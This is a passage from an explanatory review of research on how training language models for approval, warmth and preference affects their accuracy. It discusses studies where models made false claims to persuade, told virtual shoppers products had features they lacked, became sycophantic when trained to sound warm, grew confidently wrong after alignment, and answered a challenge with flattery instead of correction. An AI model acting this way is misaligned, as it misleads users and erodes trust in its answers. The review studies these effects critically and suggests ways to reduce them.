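Their most persuasive conversations show how the two factors combine. These contained 22.1 claims on average, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. Multiplying the averages gives a rough count:

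```
average conversation:            5.6 × 0.160 ≈ 0.9 false claims
most persuasive conversations:  22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6 false claims
```

If the share of false claims had stayed at 16%, the most persuasive conversations would still have contained about 3.5 false claims. A preference for more claims, without any preference for false ones, is therefore enough to explain nearly half of the increase.

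The researchers tested whether false claims are more persuasive. The largest Llama model persuaded people no better when told to use fabricated information than when simply told to use information. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims were not associated with larger shifts in opinion after controlling for the total number of claims. The researchers conclude that inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of persuasive training than a cause of its success.

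The fabrication test is weaker than it sounds, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. An increase that small might not measurably change opinions, even if each false claim were considerably more persuasive than a true one. The comparison across conditions covers a much wider range of accuracy, but the conditions differed in many other ways. Still, the two results agree, and they distinguish political persuasion from the virtual shop, where a false "yes" had an obvious advantage over the truth.

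Persuading people with many claims also makes errors harder to correct. A participant would have to check more than 20 claims to find the six or seven false ones. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, which is enough time to read the claims but not to look them up.

### Warmth without a reward

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had been concerned about the GPT-4o update's tone and style. Changing a model's tone can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer, and the warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals.

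The study, published in *Nature*, used SFT with no approval reward. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and language models and rewrote the models' replies in a warmer style meant to preserve their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. This isolates tone better than RLHF could, because a rater who prefers a warm answer may also be rewarding its content.

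A preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), breaks the results down in more detail, and its average effects are smaller than the headline range. Error rates rose by 7.4 points on average, or about 60% of a task's original error rate. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models made errors on between 4% and 35% of questions, depending on the task.

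The gap widened when the researchers added personal statements to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, the warm models' error rates were 11.9 points higher than the originals', compared with 6.8 points higher for the unmodified questions in the same analysis. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was about 11 points. The original models also made more errors when users stated false beliefs, so warmth strengthened an existing tendency.

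Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so fine-tuning had not damaged their general abilities. Their answers were also shorter (734 characters against 877), so the extra errors did not come from making more claims. When the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before.

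The cold models show that something about the warm rewriting caused the errors, but tone may not be the only cause. A rewriter who tries to sound kind may soften a correction or put reassurance ahead of it. A model trained on such replies would learn to soften corrections as well as to use friendly words. The distinction may not matter much to a developer, since asking for warmer replies is likely to produce both friendlier words and softer corrections.

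Warmth could also spread errors through RLHF even if no rater ever preferred a false answer. Under Shapira and colleagues' theory, training makes a trait more common if it is more frequent among high-reward answers, even if something else earned the reward. If users like warm answers and warm answers contain more errors, training on approval would increase both. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test this, because they trained on examples rather than users' reactions.

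### Simulated audiences and AI judges

Several of these studies replaced people with language models, either to supply the feedback or to check the facts.

| Study | Source of the training signal | Judge of accuracy | How researchers checked the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machine Bullshit* | Evaluators' immediate satisfaction | A language model | Two studies with 1,500 people in total |
| El and Zou | Personas played by GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 20 examples for each measure |
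| Hackenburg and colleagues | Real people's changes of opinion | GPT-4o with web search | 198 messages rated by two professionals |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Replies rewritten to sound warm | GPT-4o | Human annotations |

A simulated customer chooses between two messages without handling the product, so it can't discover later that the watch case isn't silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize made-up claims, which might reduce the problem. But the problem could also be worse with real users, because a simulated reader may spot a contradiction that a hurried person would miss. Their purchase test showed that people share some of the simulated customers' preferences, but participants did not judge whether the descriptions were accurate. Williams and Carroll's simulated users, whose vulnerability was part of the experiment's design, may also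 differ from real ones.

Errors by an AI judge matter most when the behaviour being measured is rare. El and Zou checked their misrepresentation measure on ten pitches that GPT-4o had flagged and ten that it had passed, and agreed with all ten passes. This sample is too small to show how often the judge wrongly flags an honest pitch. If it wrongly flagged 1% of them, those errors alone could produce Qwen's starting rate of 0.91%. An error rate that was the same for both models would not create a difference between them, but a judge that mistook enthusiastic wording for deception would flag the trained model more often even if its pitches were no less accurate.

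This is less of a concern for the virtual shop, where claims that a product had a feature it lacked rose by 56 points, because the judge only had to check whether the assistant had said yes. Misleading language is harder to classify, and the people who checked those labels for *Machine Bullshit* barely agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge matched their majority verdict 70% to 90% of the time, but that verdict is a weak standard when people disagree this much.

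The automated fact-checker that Hackenburg and colleagues used has better support, since its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. But all the messages in that check came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The automated fact-checker might be less accurate on the obscure claims that a model makes when it tries to fit 25 facts into one conversation. If it marks claims down because it can't find a source, some of the measured fall in accuracy comes from claims that are hard to verify but may be true.

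## Does alignment training make models less accurate, or only more certain?

Alignment fine-tuning has made some models more accurate and others less accurate, depending on what the training rewarded. More consistently, trained models tend to give their answers higher probabilities, even when the answers are wrong, which makes errors harder to spot. The largest study of this effect found that confident errors became at least ten times as common, but its tables contradict one another, so the exact figures are unreliable.

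### More accurate and more certain at once

A model can become more certain without learning anything. Suppose a base model faces 100 questions with two plausible answers each, and always gives one answer a probability of 60% and the other 40%. Suppose also that it is well calibrated, so the more probable answer is right on 60 of the questions. If it picks answers at random in these proportions, the share it gets right is

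```
0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%
```

Suppose training raises the probability of the more probable answer to 99% on every question. Accuracy rises to about 60%, because the model almost never gives the less probable answer. But the model now gives nearly all of the remaining 40 or so wrong answers with 99% probability. Before training, anyone who could see the probabilities would have known to check every answer, but the probabilities no longer show that the answers need checking.

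In many tests, the model always chooses the most probable next token instead of picking one at random. Accuracy in this example would then be 60% both before and after training, and only the certainty would change. Accuracy would fall only if something else happened, such as the reward favouring false answers.

### The record on accuracy

The effect on accuracy varied across the experiments described so far. InstructGPT made things up less often than its base model, and Leng and colleagues' Llama model became more accurate. Accuracy barely changed in Wen and colleagues' experiment, and it fell when Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to sound warmer.

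Hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of their paper on hallucination. Alignment fine-tuning and tools such as web search probably both contributed, but the overall trend doesn't show how much of the decline is due to each.

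Accuracy scores can also mislead, because a model can avoid an error by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. They first asked the questions with no further instruction, then told the models to guess if unsure because only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
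|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so it had scored lower because it declined to answer, not because it knew less. A fall in accuracy after alignment fine-tuning could likewise mean that a model has become more cautious rather than less knowledgeable. To tell which, a test has to count wrong answers and missing answers separately.

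In February 2026, the researchers ran SimpleQA on four leading models. They published each model's accuracy and its accuracy minus its error rate, so we can calculate its error and abstention rates to within a percentage point or two.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% |
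| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy, but it gave about as few wrong answers as Gemini 3 Pro because it declined to answer a third of the questions. The error rates are high because the questions are hard, and they are a poor guide to everyday use. Kalai and colleagues also warn that they used default settings and did not equalize costs, so the table is not a controlled ranking.

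The same experiment also tested the models for overconfidence. The researchers told them that an abstention would earn 75% of the credit for a correct answer, which makes answering worthwhile only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. This is equivalent to giving one point for a correct answer, zero for an abstention and minus three for an error. The models abstained more often than before, but all four had negative scores on that scale, which means that fewer than three in four of each model's answers were right and that each would have scored higher by never answering.

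These results show that well-resourced developers had not removed overconfidence from their models by early 2026. They don't show how alignment fine-tuning changed these four models, because nobody outside the companies can test the base models.

### Probabilities, words and behaviour

A language model can express confidence in several ways. One is token probability, the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. Another is verbalized confidence, as when a model writes "I am 80% sure". Models also signal doubt through behaviour, such as hedging or refusing to answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) asks researchers to state which of these they are measuring.

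A model can state an answer confidently even when it assigns that answer a low probability. Kalai and colleagues asked a popular chatbot for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong and all stated confidently. Because the titles varied, the chatbot had probably spread its probability over many of them. Someone who could see the probabilities would have noticed the doubt, but a user who asked only once would have seen just a confident answer.

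The best-known early evidence that alignment training harms calibration comes from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, a model released in 2023. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the report for the general pattern that base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen their calibration even when accuracy improves, as in the 60–40 example. The GPT-4 result is now old, and multiple-choice questions are an unusually easy case because the model only has to spread its probability over a few letters.

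Kalai and Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that good calibration does not make a model truthful. A model that gives each of 365 possible birthdays an equal probability is perfectly calibrated and almost always wrong. Kalai and colleagues add that an aligned model should be poorly calibrated in this statistical sense, because it should decline to guess a birthday even though its training text is full of birthdays. Some departure from the base model's probabilities is therefore desirable, but it is harmful when the model assigns high probability to an answer that is often wrong.

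### Confident errors before and after training

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) looked for this harmful kind on a large scale by comparing five open base models with the aligned versions from the same developers. The models, from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families, had between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each answered 22,267 questions from PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, and TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. The researchers told the models to reply with only a name, and a program checked each reply against a list of accepted names.

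They measured confidence by averaging the probabilities of the tokens in the reply:

```
confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)
```

Here p₁ and p_T are the probabilities of the first and last tokens, and T is the number of tokens. Huang and colleagues count a wrong answer as a confident error if this average is at least 0.95. For example, the aligned Qwen3 8B placed the Battle of Waterloo in France, with a confidence of 0.989.

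The table gives the number of confident errors for each pair of models. It also gives the share of confident answers that were wrong, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Confident errors, base → aligned | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% |
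| Qwen3 14B | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after alignment. Part of the increase arose because the aligned models were confident more often overall, giving two to four times as many confident answers as the base models. Most of those answers were correct. The last column removes this effect, and the rise is still large. For Mistral, the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from about one in 25 to one in four.

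Confidence here is an average per token, so an answer with a confidence of 0.95 can have a lower overall probability. A three-token answer that barely passes has an overall probability of 0.95³, or about 86%, so a calibrated model could get up to 14% of such answers wrong. By that standard, the two aligned models with an error share of 11% may not be overconfident at this level, but the three with shares near 25% clearly are.

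Huang and colleagues also sampled ten more replies from the aligned models for each confident error. They report that 68.4% of the errors were rigid, meaning that the same false name came back. The correct answer rarely appeared. The high probabilities would lead us to expect much of this, so it is not independent evidence of overconfidence. But it matters to anyone who checks a model by asking the same question several times, because a repeated false answer looks like confirmation. In base models, the variation in meaning across repeated answers helped to distinguish wrong answers from right ones, with a score of 0.78 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In aligned models the score was 0.51.

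Discarding the least certain answers didn't help much either. The aligned Mistral model got 74.6% of its confident answers right, and dropping the least certain fifth of them raised this only to 77.7%.

The paper's best evidence about which training stage is responsible comes from Tülu 3, a series of models trained from the Llama 3.1 8B base model using an openly documented process. Its developers released a checkpoint after each stage. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers.

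| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% |
| After SFT | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 852 | 13% |

Answers were roughly three tokens long at every stage, so length can't explain the trend. Confident errors increased at each step, including the last, where raters' preference for confident prose could not have influenced the reward. Raters who prefer assertive answers may add to overconfidence, but training can evidently produce it without them.

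A second series, based on Mistral 7B, shows how much the measure depends on wording. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT model had started to answer in longer phrases, which lowered the average probability because ordinary words such as "the" or "official" have many alternatives. Huang and colleagues try to avoid this problem by examining only the first token of each answer, where probability also became more concentrated at every stage. But the DPO model's answers ran to 30 or 40 tokens, and a model that opens most answers with the same phrase will assign a high probability to the first token whether or not the rest of the answer is correct.

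### Contradictions in the figures

The study reports opposite results on how alignment fine-tuning affected accuracy. In the main comparison, every aligned model was less accurate than its base model, by 8 to 11 percentage points. In a breakdown by question set, the four model pairs that also appear in the main comparison all showed gains, of 9 to 15 points. Mistral 7B, for example, fell from 52.3% to 41.6% in the main comparison but rose from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA in the breakdown. A difference in prompts or scoring might explain this, but the paper doesn't reconcile the figures, so it should not count as evidence on accuracy in either direction.

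The counts of confident errors are also inconsistent. For Qwen3 8B, the main comparison shows a 35-fold increase, but the breakdown shows a 10-fold increase. The count for the untrained Llama 3.1 8B is given as 23, 38 or 63 in different places. Even so, every pair shows at least a tenfold rise in each set of figures that includes it, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

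The disagreement about accuracy also affects the study's overall measure of calibration. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.018 to 0.262, or about 24 percentage points. The model's accuracy fell by about 10 points in the same comparison, which would widen the gap even if its confidence had not changed. If the model was overconfident throughout, roughly two fifths of the increase comes from a fall in accuracy that the breakdown contradicts.

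String matching is a less serious problem. A program that looks for a name can misjudge a wordy answer, and aligned models give wordier answers. But two annotators reviewed 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 493 as real factual mistakes, so string matching wrongly flagged very few. The annotators did not review the other answers, so their check can't show which accuracy figures are right.

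A bigger concern is that the base and aligned models received different prompts. The base models received an instruction and two worked examples, one naming George Orwell as the author of *1984* and the other naming Paris as the capital of France. The aligned models received the question in their usual chat format, without examples. To test whether the format was responsible, the researchers also gave three aligned models a bare prompt with no chat format.

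| Model | Base | Aligned, chat format | Aligned, bare prompt | Share of the increase that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 49% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 85% |

Removing the chat format eliminated most of the increase for Qwen and Llama and about half of it for Mistral. These counts do not support the claim in the paper's introduction that the vast majority of the increase comes from changes in the models' weights. The introduction also says that, under the bare prompt, confident errors remained 4.1 to 6.0 times as common as in the base models, but the figure for Mistral is 13.7. As a possible explanation for the format's large effect, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to their earlier finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer that appears as their own reply than in the same answer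 when the user supplies it.

The bare prompt lacked the instruction and examples that the base models received, although the paper claims the prompts were the same. We can't tell whether this difference raised or lowered the aligned models' confidence. A fair comparison would give both models the same prompt, including the examples. Until someone runs that comparison, the results from the three models suggest that training changed the weights in a way that raises confidence, and that the chat format accounts for a large part of what users of the aligned models encounter.

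The study's findings also may not apply to all models, because those tested are small by current standards and none used web search or a long chain of reasoning to answer. Within the Qwen family, the 14-billion-parameter model was no less prone to confident errors than the 8-billion-parameter one, but this is weak evidence about models many times larger.

### Why preference training keeps widening the gap

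Huang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the DPO loss, −log σ(z), where the margin z is 1/λ times the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. This loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as z grows, however large z already is.

The push towards the preferred answer is proportional to σ(−z), which shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. It shrinks slowly when λ is large. The table compares the remaining push with the push at the start, for a model that is initially undecided between the two answers in a pair and a λ of 10, the value Huang and colleagues normally used. For SFT, the push is proportional to one minus the answer's probability.

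| Probability of the preferred answer | Remaining push, SFT | Remaining push, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 95% | 10% | 85% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 67% |

SFT updates are very weak by the time the preferred answer reaches 95% probability, while DPO updates are still nearly as strong as at the start. If the preferred answer is the false equal-time explanation of lift, DPO will keep making the model more certain of it long after it has become the model's usual answer.

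The margin has no natural limit mainly because each pair usually carries a single label. If ten people had judged the same pair and six had preferred the first answer, the average loss would be

```
−0.6 · log σ(z) − 0.4 · log σ(−z)
```

This loss has a minimum at z = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. A wider margin would fit the six votes better but the four votes worse. With only one label per pair, no opposing votes limit the margin, so training treats a close vote the same as a unanimous one. The RLHF objective with a fixed reward model and a KL penalty doesn't have this particular problem, because its exact solution moves the log-odds by exactly λ times the reward gap.

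The argument so far covers only the answers in the training pairs, but the models in the study became overconfident about questions outside the training data, so the wider margins must somehow carry over. Huang and colleagues suggest that when a model lacks the relevant fact, training can widen a margin most easily by spreading the model's final scores further apart, which makes it more confident about everything. Their proof assumes this step without deriving it, but an experiment showed the pattern they expected. When they trained an instruction-tuned Mistral model with DPO on 3,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two highest-scoring first tokens on unrelated factual questions widened as they repeated the pairs.

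| Passes through the pairs | Confident errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1,615 | 47.8% |
| 1 | 1,630 | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 46.8% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 43.8% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 42.9% |

Eight passes of DPO over a small set of preference pairs raised confident errors by 49%, but one pass raised them by only about 1%. Developers seldom repeat a small set eight times, so the experiment is closer to a stress test than to normal practice. The starting model also made many confident errors already, which left DPO less room to add more than in the Tülu 3 series. Accuracy fell with repeated passes, so in this case the model became both less accurate and more certain.

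Confident errors rose with optimization pressure even in a single pass, from 1,595 at λ = 5 to 1,630 at λ = 10 and 1,701 at λ = 20. The increases are modest but fit Shapira and colleagues' theory. Huang and colleagues propose capping the margin as a remedy.

The same experiment offers some evidence that the models' internal activations still carried about as much information after training on whether an answer was right, even though their output probabilities had become less useful. The researchers trained probes on these activations to tell confident right answers from confident wrong ones. A probe near the final layer scored 0.81 before DPO and 0.80 after ten passes, where 0.5 is chance. That is more encouraging than Wen and colleagues' result for flawed programs, where a probe did little better than chance.

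A model can recognize a doubtful answer without having learned the correct one. When the aligned Mistral model made a confident error on a TriviaQA question, the correct answer's first token typically ranked sixth among all tokens. On PopQA, which covers more obscure subjects, it typically ranked 42nd. For those subjects, the model probably never learned the answer, and training made it more confident in a guess.

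### Why guessing pays

Unbounded margins can't explain the last step in the Tülu 3 series, because that stage used no preference pairs. Kalai and colleagues give an argument that can. It begins with the way most tests of language models are marked: a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, then

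```
expected score for guessing    = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
expected score for abstaining  = 0
```

Under binary grading, guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance whenever p, the chance of being right, is above zero. This is true even of a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove the result for any test graded this way, whatever the test-taker believes.

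They then checked ten widely used evaluations from leading public leaderboards to see how common binary grading is. Only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. Its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, which would probably include "I don't know", but 5 or 6 to a fair answer with factual errors or hallucinations.

Test scores influence models indirectly, because developers use them to choose between training data, methods and finished models. A version that declines to answer when it is unsure will score lower and may never be released. Reinforcement learning with binary rewards influences models directly. In Olmo 3's training, for example, a program gives each math answer a 1 or 0. In the 60–40 example, a model that picks at random in proportion to its probabilities gets an average reward of 0.52, and one that always gives the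 more probable answer gets 0.60. Training on this reward pushes the model towards complete certainty about its best guess, and the model receives no extra reward for honestly expressing 60% confidence.

This explains why a grader who marks every answer correctly can still encourage false statements. Giving no credit for expressing doubt teaches the model to answer even when it is uncertain, and the errors then come from whichever answer the model assigns the highest probability. A rater who mistakes the equal-time answer for the truth, by contrast, teaches the model that particular error.

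The proof concerns the best strategy for taking a test. Kalai and colleagues did not measure how much models guess when trained under different grading schemes, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. Their own results also show that developers can resist the incentive to guess. GPT-5-mini declined nearly two thirds of the SimpleQA questions and scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor as a result, which suggests that other training goals, such as credit for abstaining, can outweigh the incentive.

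### What reaches the user

Most products don't show users the probabilities that Huang and colleagues measured. The researchers also told the models to reply with only a name, so a base model that gave France a probability of 40% and an aligned model that gave it 99% would have produced the same word. Their study therefore doesn't show that aligned models sound more confident to users. Token probabilities matter mainly in software that uses them, for example to determine when to refer a question to a person or which machine-written answers to use as new training data.

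A model's wording matters more to users than its token probabilities. Zhou and colleagues found that RLHF models hedge less than base models, and Leng and colleagues found that models state higher confidence after PPO or DPO. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the confidence instruction-tuned models state in words is sometimes better calibrated than their token probabilities. A model might therefore fail Huang and colleagues' test and still give users a fair idea of how far to trust it, if asked how confident it is.

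Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) presents a popular version of the claim, that AI tools may be making fewer things up but present their remaining errors in more polished and confident language. The article gives no measurements of either trend, but it describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged a model's mistakes and the model responded with persuasion, partly through flattery, instead of correcting them. Showing that alignment fine-tuning caused this would require testing the model with the same challenge before and after that training.

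Developers could settle much of the question for current models, since they have the base models and can see the probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They describe their review as illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases. Most of the benchmarks in those reports already mark each answer right or wrong, so a developer would only need to record the model's confidence in each answer.

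## Can accurate example answers teach a model to invent facts?

Accurate example answers can teach a model to invent facts if they contain facts the model hasn't already learned. SFT then trains the model to give specific answers without having learned the facts behind them, and it may do the same on other questions. Controlled experiments on short questions show this clearly, though the damage was small unless training was long. Studies of longer answers suggest the same effect, but other causes could explain part of what they found.

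### How a true answer can teach guessing

The best-known account of the problem comes from John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, in an April 2023 lecture that the University of California, Berkeley released as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he said that if a model's training text covers *Star Wars*, a demonstration that gives its genre as science fiction teaches the model to answer from what it has learned. But if the text never named the spin-off film about Han Solo, a demonstration that correctly names it as *Solo* teaches the model to give answers it hasn't learned.

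Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, had already described the problem for any system that learns by imitating experts. An imitator with less information than the expert has to guess what is missing, then acts as confidently as the expert did.

Suppose a base model has read a great deal about Marie Curie and nothing about Ida Holm, an invented potter from the Danish town of Ribe. Contractors write two true demonstrations, one saying that Curie came from Warsaw and one saying that Holm came from Ribe. The Curie demonstration makes the model more likely to use what it has learned, but for Holm it has nothing to use. Suppose that, for unfamiliar people, the model gives replies such as "I don't know" 60% of the time and spreads the other 40% evenly over 100 plausible towns. SFT lowers a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the demonstrated answer's probability, and the model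 can lower it simply by no longer admitting ignorance:

```
loss before:  −ln(0.40 / 100) ≈ 5.5
loss after:   −ln(1.00 / 100) ≈ 4.6
```

The model still has no information about Holm, but the same change lowers the loss on every demonstration about an unfamiliar person's home town. Memorizing that Holm came from Ribe would lower the loss further, but only on that one demonstration. A model that has learned to guess will name a town for any unfamiliar person and be wrong 99 times in 100.

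Fact-checking the demonstrations wouldn't help, because Holm did come from Ribe. The contractor would need to find out which facts the model has already learned, which is hard. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, points out that the same difficulty arises when one language model is trained on another's answers. The new model may be trained to state facts that only the older one had learned, and to decline questions that only the older one couldn't answer. This matters for recipes such as Rufus-Air, which rely on answers that other models wrote.

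Readers who commented on Goldberg's essay raised two objections. The first was that InstructGPT's SFT models made things up less often than the base models. But the test behind that comparison measured faithfulness to a supplied text, and Goldberg's argument is about questions that a model has to answer from memory. The second was that fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights, so it should be able to store a new fact as the original training did. Experiments suggest that it can, but slowly, and that the model becomes somewhat less accurate on other facts.

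### Learning new facts at the expense of old ones

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first worked out which facts a model already knew. They took questions about topics such as places, people and companies from a public dataset and collected 170 answers to each from PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. They used ten prompts with different worked examples, and for each prompt recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples.

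They called a fact "highly known" if the model's most probable answer was right with every prompt, and "maybe known" if it was right with only some of them. A fact was "weakly known" if only random samples ever produced the right answer, and "unknown" if the model never produced it. For example, the model always named the founder of Science of Mind correctly, but it never answered that Benedict is in Hubbard County. About 36% of the facts were unknown.

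The researchers then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized training sets with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. By 50 passes the model had learned everything in the training set, and its accuracy on new questions had fallen, with larger drops for sets that contained more unknown facts.

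A simple formula fitted the results closely:

```
accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned / all examples)
                    − 8.3 · (unknown examples learned / all examples)
```

According to this formula, learning the unknown half of an evenly split training set lowers accuracy by about 4 points. In the experiment, accuracy on that set fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes.

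The table shows results for training sets that each contained only one kind of fact. The last column covers test questions whose answers the model had known best before fine-tuning. None of the test questions appeared in training.

| Facts in the training set | Accuracy on all questions, peak → 50 passes | Accuracy on highly known facts, peak → 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
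| Maybe known | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% → 41.8% | 98.0% → 95.5% |

After learning only unknown facts, the model got wrong more than two fifths of the questions it used to answer reliably. With the natural mixture, in which 36% of the facts were unknown, overall accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. The experiment also used fifty passes over the training data, far more than developers normally use. It is therefore strong evidence that the mechanism exists, but it suggests that the effect is modest in ordinary fine-tuning.

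The damage also spread to other kinds of question, so learning unknown facts about where places are could cause errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to answer without using what it knew. Storing new facts may instead have disturbed old ones. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Sun and colleagues found that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned to place one person in Ribe might then place other people there.

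### Adding facts with less damage

Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest some ways to limit the harm. Stopping training when accuracy peaks avoids most of it, but the model then learns few of the new facts. Stopping early is also harder when one training run covers many tasks, each with its own best stopping point. Developers can instead remove facts the model doesn't know from the demonstrations, but then it sees no examples of questions it should decline. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta checked Llama 3's examples against the model's existing knowledge.

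To supply such examples, the researchers kept the unknown questions but changed their answers to "I don't know". After 50 passes on a set split evenly between known and unknown questions, the model answered 55.6% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 61% to 21% of all test questions, while correct answers fell from 39% to 34%. Accuracy on the questions the model answered was as high after 50 passes as at its peak. This fits the idea of a learned habit, since the unfamiliar questions did much less damage once their answers no longer required knowledge the model lacked.

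These results come from one model and very short answers. The model could repeat the new facts when it saw the training questions again, but the researchers didn't test whether it could use them in other contexts.

### What a model says when it doesn't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) offer a more general account of the habit in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. A model that can't learn the answer to each unfamiliar question can still lower its loss with a blind guess, which is whatever reply does best on average across all the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues propose that the model then falls back on this reply for any unfamiliar question. In the Ribe example, the blind guess is to name one of the 100 towns at random.

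Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In the first model's training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the letters A to D. In the second model's, they were all B or C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

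In a similar experiment with trivia questions, a model trained only on true answers invented more answers as questions became less familiar. When the training answer to unfamiliar questions was "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as familiarity fell. When the same number of "I don't know" replies were assigned to questions at random, the model's behaviour didn't depend on how familiar a question was. The effect therefore depends on which questions are paired with "I don't know", as well as how many.

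Reinforcement learning has its own version of the blind guess, which depends on the reward for declining. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. With four options, a random guess earns on average

```
0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75
```

The model guessed at unfamiliar questions when declining also earned −3, but declined to answer them when declining earned 0. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that grading can reward guessing.

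Reward models can learn a bad default in the same way. If the unfamiliar answers in a reward model's training data all have high scores, it will also score other unfamiliar answers highly, even false ones. Kang and colleagues showed this with short answers, then with biographies and plot summaries. They trained one reward model on text by GPT-3.5, a larger model that knew more, and another on text by Llama 2 7B, the base model they were fine-tuning.

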